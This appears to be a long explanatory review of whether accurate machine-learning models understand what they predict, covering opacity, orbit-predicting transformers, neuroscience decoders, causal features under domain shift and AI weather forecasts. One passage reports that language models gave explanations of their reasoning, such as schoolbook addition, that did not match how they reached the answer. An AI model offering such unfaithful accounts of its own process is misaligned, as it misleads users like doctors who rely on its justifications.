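Sullivan supports the fourth step with three example networks, one of which identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, so Sullivan thinks the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

Another model, Deep Patient, learned from the hospital records of about 700,000 people to predict 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia. Its results show that records contain enough information for such forecasts and suggest patterns that researchers could test, but they don't explain why anyone falls ill. The model also predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so knowing that a patient was tested does little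 to help predict the disease. If so, the model was relying partly on doctors' decisions, much as the first Epic Sepsis Model relied on antibiotic orders.

The last network guessed sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five photographs of each man, it could tell a gay man from a straight man 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both orientation and facial features. But the network also responded to grooming and to the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones. The link between the network and the origins of orientation is too weak for the network to explain them.

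### Does the argument clear opacity?

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the third is weaker than it looks. People who use Schelling's model know the rule that produces the result and lack only details that don't affect it. In Deep Patient, the rule itself is hidden. Its developers know how it was trained, but they could know much the same about a network that predicted the weather, and they can't tell from this which facts about a patient matter.

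In *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, Räz and Beisbart (2022) argue, against Sullivan, that the current lack of understanding of deep neural networks does limit what people can understand with them. In their view, Sullivan's claim holds only for a weak notion of understanding and fails when understanding means being able to explain something.

The fourth step also has a gap, because comparing equally opaque networks can show that the link matters but not that opacity is irrelevant. Showing that would require models that differ in opacity but have the same evidence behind them. The pneumonia project came close, since the regression and the neural networks were trained on data from the same patients. Researchers could look for misleading patterns like the asthma one in the regression but not in the networks, whose opacity kept them from finding out which links needed evidence.

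The melanoma network has this problem too. Dermatology connects the appearance of moles with cancer, but a network may be responding to surgical ink. A hospital needs evidence connecting cancer with whatever this particular network uses, and somebody has to examine the network or test it on altered images to get that evidence. Sullivan could accept this, since she claims only that understanding doesn't depend *directly* on transparency. Opacity would still matter a good deal in practice, because it makes link uncertainty harder to reduce.

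Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions the comparison with toy models like Schelling's and treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, a term that usually means models that describe a regularity in the observations but not what produces it. If Deep Patient is such a model, stronger evidence for the link would confirm that the pattern is real but not explain it. Clinical studies might then provide an explanation, and the network's contribution would have been to suggest where to look. Sullivan anticipates something like this and replies that even if models are temporary tools, people don't need to see inside them to learn more about the world.

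### Prediction against understanding in the brain

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, is less optimistic about opaque models. In the two research areas she examines, scientists learn the least from the models that predict best.

Researchers decode intended movement from the motor cortex so that a paralysed person could steer a cursor or a robotic arm. A method from 1986 assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires most when the person intends to move that way. The predicted movement is the sum of the preferred directions, weighted by how fast each neuron fires. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires 30 times a second and one that prefers "left" fires 10 times, the predicted movement is about 18 degrees left of straight down. Anyone can work out that the arm would move further to the left if the second neuron fired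 faster.

The method also assumes that preferred directions are spread evenly and that firing follows a simple curve. Both assumptions are false, but engineers still used the method for nearly three decades. Neural networks have since proved faster and more accurate than even its improved successors, but the networks' builders can't describe how firing relates to movement.

The same thing happened in vision research. Early models treated a cell in the eye or the visual cortex as adding up the light in one part of its field of view and subtracting the light in another. They predicted responses to dots and bars fairly well but failed on photographs. Networks trained on 25 minutes of moving images do much better. One trained only on random flicker even made fairly good predictions for natural scenes, which the earlier models couldn't do.

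Chirimuuta gives four reasons why the older models are easier to understand. Scientists can draw them as wiring diagrams. The models rest on stated assumptions about what neurons do. Their outputs change in proportion to their inputs. Scientists also know what function each model computes, so they can ask why a brain would compute that one rather than another. A trained network has none of these advantages. Better tools for reading networks would help, but even a fully written-out function would have too many interacting terms for a person to see what follows from it. She expects the trade-off between prediction and understanding to last, though only for systems as complicated as the brain and for predictions outside simplified laboratory conditions.

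Chirimuuta's comparison assumes that the older models provide understanding even though they are wrong about the neurons. She defends this with the view, shared by de Regt and Elgin, that false models can help people understand. But a useful idealisation should get something right about the system, and the early visual models fail on everyday scenes, so they may explain little beyond how cells respond to bars of light.

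Crook and Kästner reply in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that neural networks are hard to understand but that neuroscience faces no fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding. A laboratory can indeed use both kinds of model, or use a network's successes to find out where the simple model goes wrong. The trade-off is between two models, and it doesn't follow that a science must give up one aim to pursue the other. The trade-off also exists only when one model is meaningfully more accurate than the other. In Broward County, a rule with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS, so a court there would gain little accuracy by accepting a formula it can't see.

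### Orbits without gravity

Scientists might fail to learn a mechanism from a network because the network is hard to read, or because it contains no mechanism. Planetary motion is a good place to look for the difference, since people already know the answer. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict its position. Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

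F = G m₁m₂ / r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that can predict orbits, as Kepler did, also learns something like Newton's law of gravitation. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on these sequences. It had 109 million adjustable numbers, and its only task was to predict the next position.

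On new solar systems, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' true positions (an R² above 0.9999). Its average squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that predicts each planet will stay where it is.

Such accuracy is compatible with either kind of knowledge. To tell them apart, Vafa and colleagues looked at how the network learns something new from a few examples. As the no-free-lunch theorem implies, every learner extends some patterns more readily than others. A network that had absorbed Newtonian mechanics should readily extend patterns that depend on the quantities in Newton's laws. Their test, the *inductive bias probe*, works as follows:

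1. The researchers pick a candidate mechanism and list the facts that matter under it, which they call the state. For Newtonian mechanics, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They invent many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state. For the orbits they made 100 datasets of 100 examples, each with its own formula for combining the facts.
3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, meaning that they train it a little further on those examples.
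4. Every copy then makes predictions for the same new orbits.
5. The researchers compare the predictions for pairs of orbits. If the network relies on the state, orbits in nearly the same state should get similar predictions from each copy, and orbits in very different states should often get different ones.
6. They repeat the exercise with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, to find out how similar the predictions ought to be.

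The probe tests whether the network makes the kind of predictions that somebody using the mechanism would make. It doesn't grade them as right or wrong, because many formulas fit 100 examples. The transformer failed this test, making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar ones. A version with only two bodies of comparable mass did no better.

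A more direct test asked for the force itself. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and had a program search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples produced five formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was

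F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't mention distance at all. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that looked up the most similar true states, the same program found Newton's law in all five samples.

This test was fair in one respect. No network could work out a planet's mass from its positions, because the mass hardly affects the orbit. But the fine-tuning data included two known forces from each test orbit, so the network only had to fill in the effect of distance.

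It is safer to conclude from the five formulas that the network's force predictions follow no simple law than that the network contains five laws of gravity. A program that searches for formulas will return one for any set of numbers, and it can easily return different ones for different samples of an irregular pattern. The network may also have contained something like force that fine-tuning failed to use.

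Networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello chose a legal next move more than 99% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to reproduce the board, it often got pieces wrong but in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. In new tasks, the networks tended to treat boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves. Apparently the networks had learned only as much about the board as their training task required.

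### Newton from two positions

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbit failure to the network's design. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins instead of as a number. Every bin started training with its own random code, so the network had no information at the start that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Even after the network had trained on 20 billion of these codes, the best linear reading of them matched the true coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. A network that can't measure distance well has little chance of learning how force depends on it.

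Liu and colleagues made three changes, using a simpler simulation with one planet and a fixed sun. First, they gave the network the coordinates as continuous numbers instead of bins. This alone made long forecasts unstable, because each small error fed into the next prediction until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Second, they added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from errors. With a suitable amount of noise, the continuous version beat the binned one at every training set size they tried.

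The third change was to the context window, the number of past positions the network can use. They trained some networks with 100 positions and others with two, then checked how well they could read off various quantities from the networks' internal activity:

| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Gravitational force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

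With a long window, the network seems to work like Kepler, fitting an ellipse to the path so far and continuing along it. With two positions it has to do something closer to Newton's calculation. If r stands for the planet's position relative to the sun, M for the sun's mass and Δt for a short time step, then

r(next) ≈ 2r(now) − r(before) − GM r(now) Δt² / |r(now)|³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Two positions supply everything except the pull of gravity, so the network has to learn that pull.

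The Newtonian network was less accurate than the Keplerian one, which had smaller errors over longer forecasts because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise. This resembles Shmueli's example of a wrong formula that predicts better than the right one. A developer who chose between the networks by their test scores would have discarded the one that represents force.

Together the studies suggest that near-perfect prediction doesn't guarantee that a network represents the mechanism. The failure isn't built into transformers, since a modest redesign produced one in which force is easy to find. But the redesign depended on already knowing the mechanism. Liu and colleagues tried a window of two because Newton's equation needs two positions, and nobody knows the equivalent restriction for models that predict rearrest or sepsis.

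Liu and colleagues show that the force can be read from a network's activity, but not that the network would use this information in a new task, which Vafa's probe measures. The sun's pull was the same in every simulation, so the network never had to learn how gravity depends on mass. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian model would cope far better with unfamiliar conditions.

Researchers have had mixed results looking for mechanisms inside scientific models of less well understood subjects. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, report that models trained on protein sequences contain features matching known binding sites, the places where other molecules attach. Results were weaker for models trained on gene activity in single cells. Their internal patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others, and they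 were no better than simpler methods at predicting the effect of disturbing a gene. Posner and colleagues describe interpretability research as "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". They conclude that developers have to encourage explanatory structure during training, which fits what Liu and colleagues found.

### Rules of thumb and real procedures in language models

Language models also learn by making predictions, in their case of the next piece of text. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this can nevertheless lead them to form concepts, connect those concepts into facts and sometimes find general principles. One of the clearest examples of a principle comes from a much smaller network trained on clock arithmetic, where 8 plus 6 makes 2 on a twelve-hour dial. For a long time it seemed only to memorise its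 examples, but after a researcher left it training over a holiday, it could solve problems that were not in its training data. Other researchers later found that the network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles, so the sum starts again from zero after a full turn.

Larger models also contain procedures like this. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a study of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. When asked which month comes eight months after June, the model converts June to 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The same 28 artificial neurons do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

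Other calculations look much less like standard methods. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59, one part of it estimates that the answer is near 92. Another uses only the final digits to determine that the answer ends in 5. Neither is a method of addition on its own, but together they give 95, because it is the only number ending in 5 that is close enough to 92.

A model that uses such tricks may still understand addition, because a rule of thumb that is unreliable by itself can be part of a reliable procedure. Someone commits what Queloz and Beckmann call the *heuristic exclusion fallacy* if they discover that an answer depends partly on such a rule and conclude that no reliable procedure produced it.

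A model can get an exact answer to an arithmetic problem by combining a rough estimate with the correct final digit, as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. If the correct answer is 95 and the model estimates 89, the nearest number ending in 5 is 85, and the model gets the answer wrong. So whether two rules of thumb make a sound method depends on how good they are across the whole range of problems, and somebody has to check. Combining weak clues can also fail completely. In one experiment, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, classified film reviews reliably, but it relied on the names of actors who happened to appear in favourable or unfavourable reviews. Swapping the name often reversed the verdict. More clues of that sort wouldn't have helped it classify reviews of films with different actors.

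Examining a model's internal activity can show how it reached an answer. Researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the right ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. It answered visual disturbances, which was sensible because her symptoms suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The researchers found internal activity representing preeclampsia, although the prompt never mentioned it. When they suppressed that activity, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits an alternative diagnosis of a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

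This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, carried out on the model, and it is good evidence that the diagnosis influenced the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model represents how the disease works, because a student who had memorised which symptoms go with which diseases could reach the answer in the same way. The experiment also covers only one prompt. To find out whether a model represents the mechanism, researchers would have to ask it what a treatment would change, then check which internal activity the answer depended on.

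A model's failures need to be interpreted as carefully as its successes. In 2024, researchers trained a network on the turns of Manhattan taxis, found that its behaviour implied impossible streets, and concluded that it had not recovered the city's map. Queloz and Beckmann, drawing on their own forthcoming work, say that the network did contain an accurate map but failed to track the taxi's position on unusually long trips or forced detours. That fault would need a different repair, although both faults produce wrong routes. Vafa's orbit network might conceivably contain a similarly hidden structure, but Liu and colleagues found a poor spatial map in it, which makes this less likely.

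Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its answer comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal parts that reliably track the relevant structure of the subject, are correctly activated by the case, and control the output. Different parts may do this on different occasions. Researchers can test this definition, at least in principle. But if people count every success as understanding and explain every failure as good circuitry badly used, no behaviour could count against the claim that a model understands. Avoiding this requires evidence from inside the model, which is still patchy for the largest models.

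Abilities that usually go together in people can also be separate in a language model. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but it had not used that method. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem must rhyme. It then rhymed "out" with "soft", and when asked, said that the two words don't rhyme. A doctor who asks a chatbot to justify a diagnosis may therefore get a correct explanation of the disease that has little to do with how the model reached its answer.

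## Whether causal knowledge makes predictions hold up in new settings

Liu and colleagues guessed that a network that represents gravity would predict better under unfamiliar conditions than one that only fits ellipses, but they didn't test this. Many researchers expect predictive models in general to hold up better in new settings if they represent causes. If they are right, courts and hospitals have a practical reason to want models that capture why people reoffend or fall ill, beyond predicting accurately, because such models should fail less often when the population of defendants or patients changes.

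### The invariance argument

Versions of the argument go back at least to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1944. It runs as follows:

1. The mechanism that produces an outcome stays the same when other things about the setting change. A virus infects cells in the same way in Boston and in Nairobi.
2. Other correlations with the outcome depend on local circumstances, such as which scanner a hospital owns or how quickly its doctors order antibiotics, so they vary from place to place.
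3. A model whose only inputs are the outcome's direct causes relies on the mechanism alone.
4. So its predictions hold up better in new settings than those of a model that also uses other correlations.

The first premise is more plausible for viruses than for crime. In Chicago, the weight for having a single caregiver rose sharply between two generations, so even if family structure influences arrests, its influence may not be constant.

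The conclusion also goes further than the premises, which imply only that the relation a causal model has learned stays correct, while the relations other models have learned may change. Another model can get worse in a new setting and still be more accurate than the causal one.

### Exposure and fever

Suppose half the patients at a clinic have an infection. Exposure to an infected relative is one cause of it. Three-quarters of the exposed patients are infected and three-quarters of the unexposed are not, so exposure matches the outcome 75% of the time. Fever is an effect of the infection, and at this clinic it matches the outcome 90% of the time.

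A model trained on both features will predict from fever whenever the two disagree, because among 1,000 patients, fever alone gives the correct prediction for 225 and exposure alone does for 75. The model's yes-or-no predictions are therefore 90% accurate, compared with 75% for a model that uses only exposure.

Now move both models to clinics where other illnesses also cause fever, or where more patients take drugs that lower their temperature:

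| Clinic | Fever matches infection | Accuracy with exposure only | Accuracy with both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| Second | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Third | 60% | 75% | 60% |

At the second clinic, the model with both features loses ten percentage points and the causal model loses none, but the model with both features is still better. It does worse than the causal model only where fever matches the infection less than 75% of the time.

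The probabilities become inaccurate before the yes-or-no predictions do. For a patient with fever but no exposure, the model with both features gives a risk of 75%, while the true risk at the second clinic is 57%. The exposure-only model is still calibrated there, but its estimate for the same patient is further off, at 25%.

### The best worst case

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the exact form of the claim before testing it. Let 𝒬 be the set of all settings that could result from interventions on the features. Each model f has a worst setting in 𝒬, where its expected error is largest:

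worst-case error of f = max over Q in 𝒬 of (expected error of f in Q)

The causal model has the smallest worst-case error of any model, which makes it the *minimax* choice. This holds under the following assumptions:

- The features include all direct causes of the outcome.
- The mechanism that turns those causes into the outcome is the same in every setting.
- A new setting differs from the training data only through interventions on the features, though these can be as large as anyone likes.

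A very bad case at the clinic would be one where every patient has been exposed and takes a drug that suppresses fever. Three-quarters of these patients are infected. The model that follows fever predicts that none are, so it is correct for 25% of them, while the exposure-only model predicts that all are and is correct for 75%. No model can guarantee more than 75% accuracy, because the drug removes all the information that fever would give.

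How useful that guarantee is depends on how likely such cases are. Nastl and Hardt note that under milder interventions, other models can have much smaller errors than the causal one. In their simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy in a new setting only after a strong shift.

Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, simulated such a shift. They trained models to predict lung cancer in an imaginary observational study. Models that used smoking, diet and lung volume did better on new cases from the same study than models that used only smoking and diet. In an imaginary randomised trial, where lung volume was no longer correlated with smoking, the models without lung volume did better. The researchers built the argument's assumptions into the simulation, so it confirms only that the argument works when those assumptions hold.

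### What an agent must know to cope with every shift

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove something like the converse of the minimax result. They show that any agent with low *regret* under every shift in a large enough set must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. An agent here is a person or program that makes decisions to obtain a payoff, and its regret in a setting is the difference between the best expected payoff available there and the one it gets.

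These shifts are *local interventions*, which change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as exposing every patient or adding two degrees to every temperature. They also include mixtures, in which each of several interventions happens with a stated probability.

The proof looks for the mixtures at which the agent's best decision changes. Suppose the agent has to guess whether a patient is infected, without any information about that patient, and gets a point for being right. It learns only that somebody exposed the patient deliberately with probability q, and otherwise gave the patient a treatment that rules out infection. The chance of infection is then

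q × P(infected | do(exposed)) = 0.75q

The best guess changes from "not infected" to "infected" when the probability of infection reaches 50%, at q = 2/3. An observer who didn't know the effect of exposure could vary q, see the agent's guess change at 2/3, and calculate the effect as 0.5 ÷ 2/3, or 75%.

The same procedure can show that an agent is wrong about causes. If somebody induces a fever instead, the patient's chance of infection stays at 50%, so the agent has no reason to guess "infected" until q reaches 1. An agent that believed fever caused infection, and so put the chance at 90%, would switch to "infected" when q reached about 0.56 and lose points.

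With enough mixtures, Richens and Everitt can recover the whole causal model from the agent's decisions. If the agent is only nearly optimal, it switches decisions at slightly wrong points, so the recovered model is slightly wrong. When regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it.

The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the setting, and it excludes a few finely tuned environments in which some variable has no effect on the expected payoff. It also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that can cope with unannounced shifts needs at least as much knowledge. A more restrictive condition is that the agent's decision must not influence the variables that determine its payoff. Predicting who has sepsis meets this condition, but choosing a treatment does not, because the treatment changes what happens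 to the patient. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem could be proved without this condition.

A "large enough" set of shifts includes every local intervention on every relevant variable in the environment, even variables the agent can't observe, and every mixture of those interventions. A sepsis model that works in twenty hospitals has performed well under only twenty shifts, most of them probably mild, so the theorem implies nothing definite about what the model has learned. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that performs well under fewer shifts to have learned some causal facts, but not all of them.

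The set also leaves out changes that aren't naturally described as interventions, such as selection bias and new variables. An agent could handle every intervention and still fail when a court starts scoring only the defendants prosecutors have selected.

Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires the agent to have "understanding", in the sense of having learned a causal model. The agent's decisions contain the causal information, but a doctor who sees one score at a time can't extract it.

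The theorem also gives no reason to discard by-products. An agent with a causal model of the clinic can use fever as long as fever is informative. If it learns that malaria has arrived and fever now matches the infection only 60% of the time, it can switch to exposure. Its accuracy at the three clinics would be 90%, 80% and 75%, matching the better of the two fixed models at each one.

### Sixteen tests on real data

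Nastl and Hardt tested the simpler strategy of predicting an outcome only from its causes. They used 16 prediction tasks, including diabetes, unemployment, voting, sepsis and deaths in hospital. Each dataset covered several domains, such as different states or groups of people, so they could train models in some domains and test them in others.

For each task, they used published research to sort the features. Of the 25 features in the diabetes data, they classed four as causal, including education and past smoking. A wider group of 17 "arguably causal" features included these four and others, such as obesity and exercise, that diabetes may also influence. Six features, including high blood pressure and heart disease, were probably effects of diabetes.

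After training about 42,000 models, they found no task in which causal features did better:

- In all 16 tasks, models with every feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, both in the training domains and in new ones. The arguably causal features also matched or beat the strictly causal ones.
- In seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the commoner outcome for everybody.
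- Accuracy fell significantly less on moving to a new domain with all features than with causal ones in seven tasks. The reverse was true only for hospital deaths, where the causal model predicted the commoner outcome throughout.
- Five tasks had features that were probably effects of the outcome. Adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains every time.

Algorithms meant to find stable relationships didn't help either. In the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run them, these algorithms did no better than ordinary methods using the arguably causal features.

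The researchers also tried 500 random sets of features for each task. Some of these sets clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether pupils would answer a question correctly. The successful sets all left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. That skill is almost certainly a cause of whether a pupil answers correctly, so this exception doesn't support the idea that relying on causes makes predictions hold up better in new settings.

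The comparison puts causal models at a disadvantage in one respect. For hospital deaths, Nastl and Hardt were confident about only five causes among 7,491 features, and a model limited to those five leaves out a great deal of information. Using only those five also violates the assumption that the features include every direct cause. But a hospital or court that wanted a causal model would have the same problem, since nobody has a complete list of the causes of rearrest.

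### Unstable causes and hidden ones

Two replies appeared in 2025. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains. In the income data, for example, this relation changed a lot for place of birth and race, although Nastl and Hardt had classed both as causal. It barely changed for many of the non-causal features. Machlanski and colleagues infer that the "causal" features were either misclassified or confounded by an unmeasured variable, so the experiment didn't meet the theory's assumptions.

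They add a simulation in which the outcome follows the formula

outcome = a × cause + s × (weighted sum of other features) + noise

The models learn from data with s = 1. Using all the features works best if s is still 1 in the test, and using the cause alone works best if s changes to −1. In this formula the other features also help produce the outcome, so they differ from the "cause" mainly in that the researchers reversed their effect. The simulation shows that stable features are better than unstable ones, which nobody disputes.

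Their criticism of the classification is fair, but it supports Nastl and Hardt's practical case as much as it weakens it. If researchers who consult the literature can't pick out the stable causes, other developers probably can't either. If developers first checked each feature's stability across domains, they would be choosing features for their stability, and the causal label wouldn't affect the choice.

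In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) suggest that extra features help because of a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences both the features and the outcome. When this variable becomes more or less common, it causes concept shift, even if every mechanism stays the same. A feature that causes nothing can then be useful because it carries information about the hidden variable.

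In the earlier example of homeless defendants, a model with no housing data predicted a rearrest rate of 24% for a county where the true rate was 40%. Suppose that letters from the court come back undelivered for 80% of homeless defendants and 10% of the others. Returned mail doesn't cause crime, but a model that includes it would predict an average rate of 29% in that county, which closes about a third of the gap.

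Reddy and colleagues also prove that, with hidden confounders of this sort, predicting well can require both relationships that hold everywhere and relationships specific to each environment. They report evidence that hidden confounding is common in the kind of data Nastl and Hardt used.

### How the theorem and the experiment fit together

Richens and Everitt's theorem and Nastl and Hardt's results don't contradict each other. The theorem covers every possible intervention, whereas moving from one American state to another seems more like moving to the second clinic, where the by-product loses some of its value but is still the better predictor. The agent in the theorem also learns what has changed and can adjust, while Nastl and Hardt's models were fixed. And an agent can know which features are causes without using only those features to predict.

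Nastl and Hardt suggest a reason why using all available features can work. Under covariate shift, the best predictor for one domain is also the best for the other, and recording more features can bring the change between domains closer to covariate shift, as recording housing did.

Some real shifts are much larger. In Indiana, for example, recognising the hospital no longer helped Zech's network predict pneumonia. Nastl and Hardt themselves name predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital as a problem where causal methods may be useful. Moving care out of hospital is an intervention on treatment, and asthma, which is associated with a lower risk of death in the hospital records, would then be associated with a higher one.

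Restricting a model to known causes is usually a bad choice for an ordinary move to another county or hospital. Causal knowledge seems more useful for identifying particular inputs that are likely to become unreliable. Someone who knows why doctors order antibiotics can see that a sepsis model shouldn't depend on those orders, and someone who knows that a clinic has started giving out fever-reducing drugs can stop relying on temperature readings.

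### Pricing lotteries in 44 groups of people

A theory can also help by connecting new inputs to old ones. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, using experimental data from 14 earlier papers. In those experiments, 44 groups of participants stated how much guaranteed money they would accept in place of a lottery.

They compared two economic theories with two flexible machine-learning methods. Expected utility theory has one adjustable number here, for how much a person dislikes risk. Cumulative prospect theory has four, and also allows for people giving too much or too little weight to small chances. One of the flexible methods, a random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees.

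Within a group, both flexible methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 cases, though not by much. Prospect theory's error was on average 6% higher than the random forest's.

Andrews and colleagues then fitted each model to one group and tested it on another. They divided its error by the smallest error that any of the models achieved when fitted to the second group, so 1 is about as good as possible. Leaving out the best and worst 5% of transfers, the ratio ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both sometimes transferred almost perfectly, but prospect theory's bad transfers were much less bad, which is the kind of advantage we would expect from the minimax argument.

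The theories and the flexible methods had nearly identical transfer errors among 30 of the groups, which all came from a single study that offered people in 30 countries almost exactly the same lotteries. So the theories helped predict how people would respond to new lotteries, but had no advantage in predicting how new people would respond to familiar ones.

Andrews and colleagues explain this with a small example. People in one group value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Expected utility theory and a decision tree can both fit this perfectly. A second group values the same lottery at $4, so both models are off by a dollar. A third group values a different lottery, which pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, at $11. The theory predicts just under $11. The tree was fitted to only the first lottery, so it predicts $3, even though the new lottery always pays at least $10.

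This is good evidence that structure helps with unfamiliar inputs, but the structure isn't necessarily an understanding of why people choose as they do. Prospect theory is largely a compact description of choices, and much of its advantage in the example comes from the constraint that a lottery is worth something between its smallest and largest prize. The theories' advantage also shrank, but didn't disappear, when Andrews and colleagues trained the models on data from three groups instead of one.

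Whether causal knowledge helps a risk model in a new setting depends on what changes. A good theory might help a court score a person whose combination of age and record doesn't appear in its data. But if the same kinds of people start being arrested less often, the theory's weights become outdated, just as any other model's would.

### Heat that no model has seen at that place

AI weather models, which learn from decades of past weather, now beat conventional forecasts on most standard measures. Conventional forecasts solve the equations that govern the atmosphere step by step, so understanding should be a strong advantage in weather forecasting. A record-breaking heatwave is a good test of whether the AI models can predict conditions outside the data they learned from.

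Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, reported that AI models forecast record-breaking weather less well than numerical models. The published version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), defined a record as a value beyond anything at the same place in the same calendar month between 1979 and 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with neighbouring places and times counted separately.

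The researchers compared several AI models with HRES, the main high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Most of the AI models were more accurate overall, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew steadily as events exceeded the previous record by more. Zhang says in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that the AI models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling". His colleague Sebastian Engelke concluded in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

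Later studies in 2026 undermine much of this. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single forecast and are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. HRES also gives a single forecast, but it follows one possible future. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 degrees, and the record is 41. The best forecast of the average is 39. If the record is broken, the high will be 42 and this forecast will be three degrees too low, even though it is based on exactly the right odds. A perfect forecast of the average will therefore appear to have an upper limit if we look only at record days.

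Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the observed weather, exceeded the record. HRES still did better, but this check also compares an average with a single possible future.

A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together represent the range of possible weather. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based one for heat over land in 2022. They also included a version of the physics ensemble with a simple statistical correction, fitted to its forecasts for 2018 and 2019. The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between the forecast probability of a record and what happened, counted as 1 or 0:

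| | Physics | Physics, corrected | WeatherGen (AI) | WeatherNext 2 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Brier score for records, three days ahead, compared with physics | – | 14% better | 21% better | 24% better |

The correction in the second column adds no knowledge of the atmosphere, yet it removes most of the physics ensemble's missed records, much as Ohlin's annual updates improved the Illinois parole table.

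The results depend on which temperature data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues mostly used the European Centre's own estimate of conditions at the start of each forecast. With ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, the AI models no longer had a consistent advantage, and three days ahead the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records. The two datasets often differ on whether a record fell. One has 795,818 heat records for 2022 and the other 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better, by 7% and 10% at three days.

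In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles, mainly against ERA5, and looked at how far the weather exceeded the old record. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34% better than the physics ensemble on the chance and size of heat records. Their advantage grew to between 55 and 62% for heat at least two local standard deviations beyond the record, whereas a ceiling on their forecasts would have reduced it.

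That last figure needs some caution, because only 28 such cases occurred. Most of the improvement came from days without a record, since the physics ensemble predicted these extreme records about eight times as often as they happened. In the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than those of the physics ensemble. Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting, but it is different from predicting a disaster. The results for wind were also mixed, and one small AI model did worse than the physics-based forecasts throughout.

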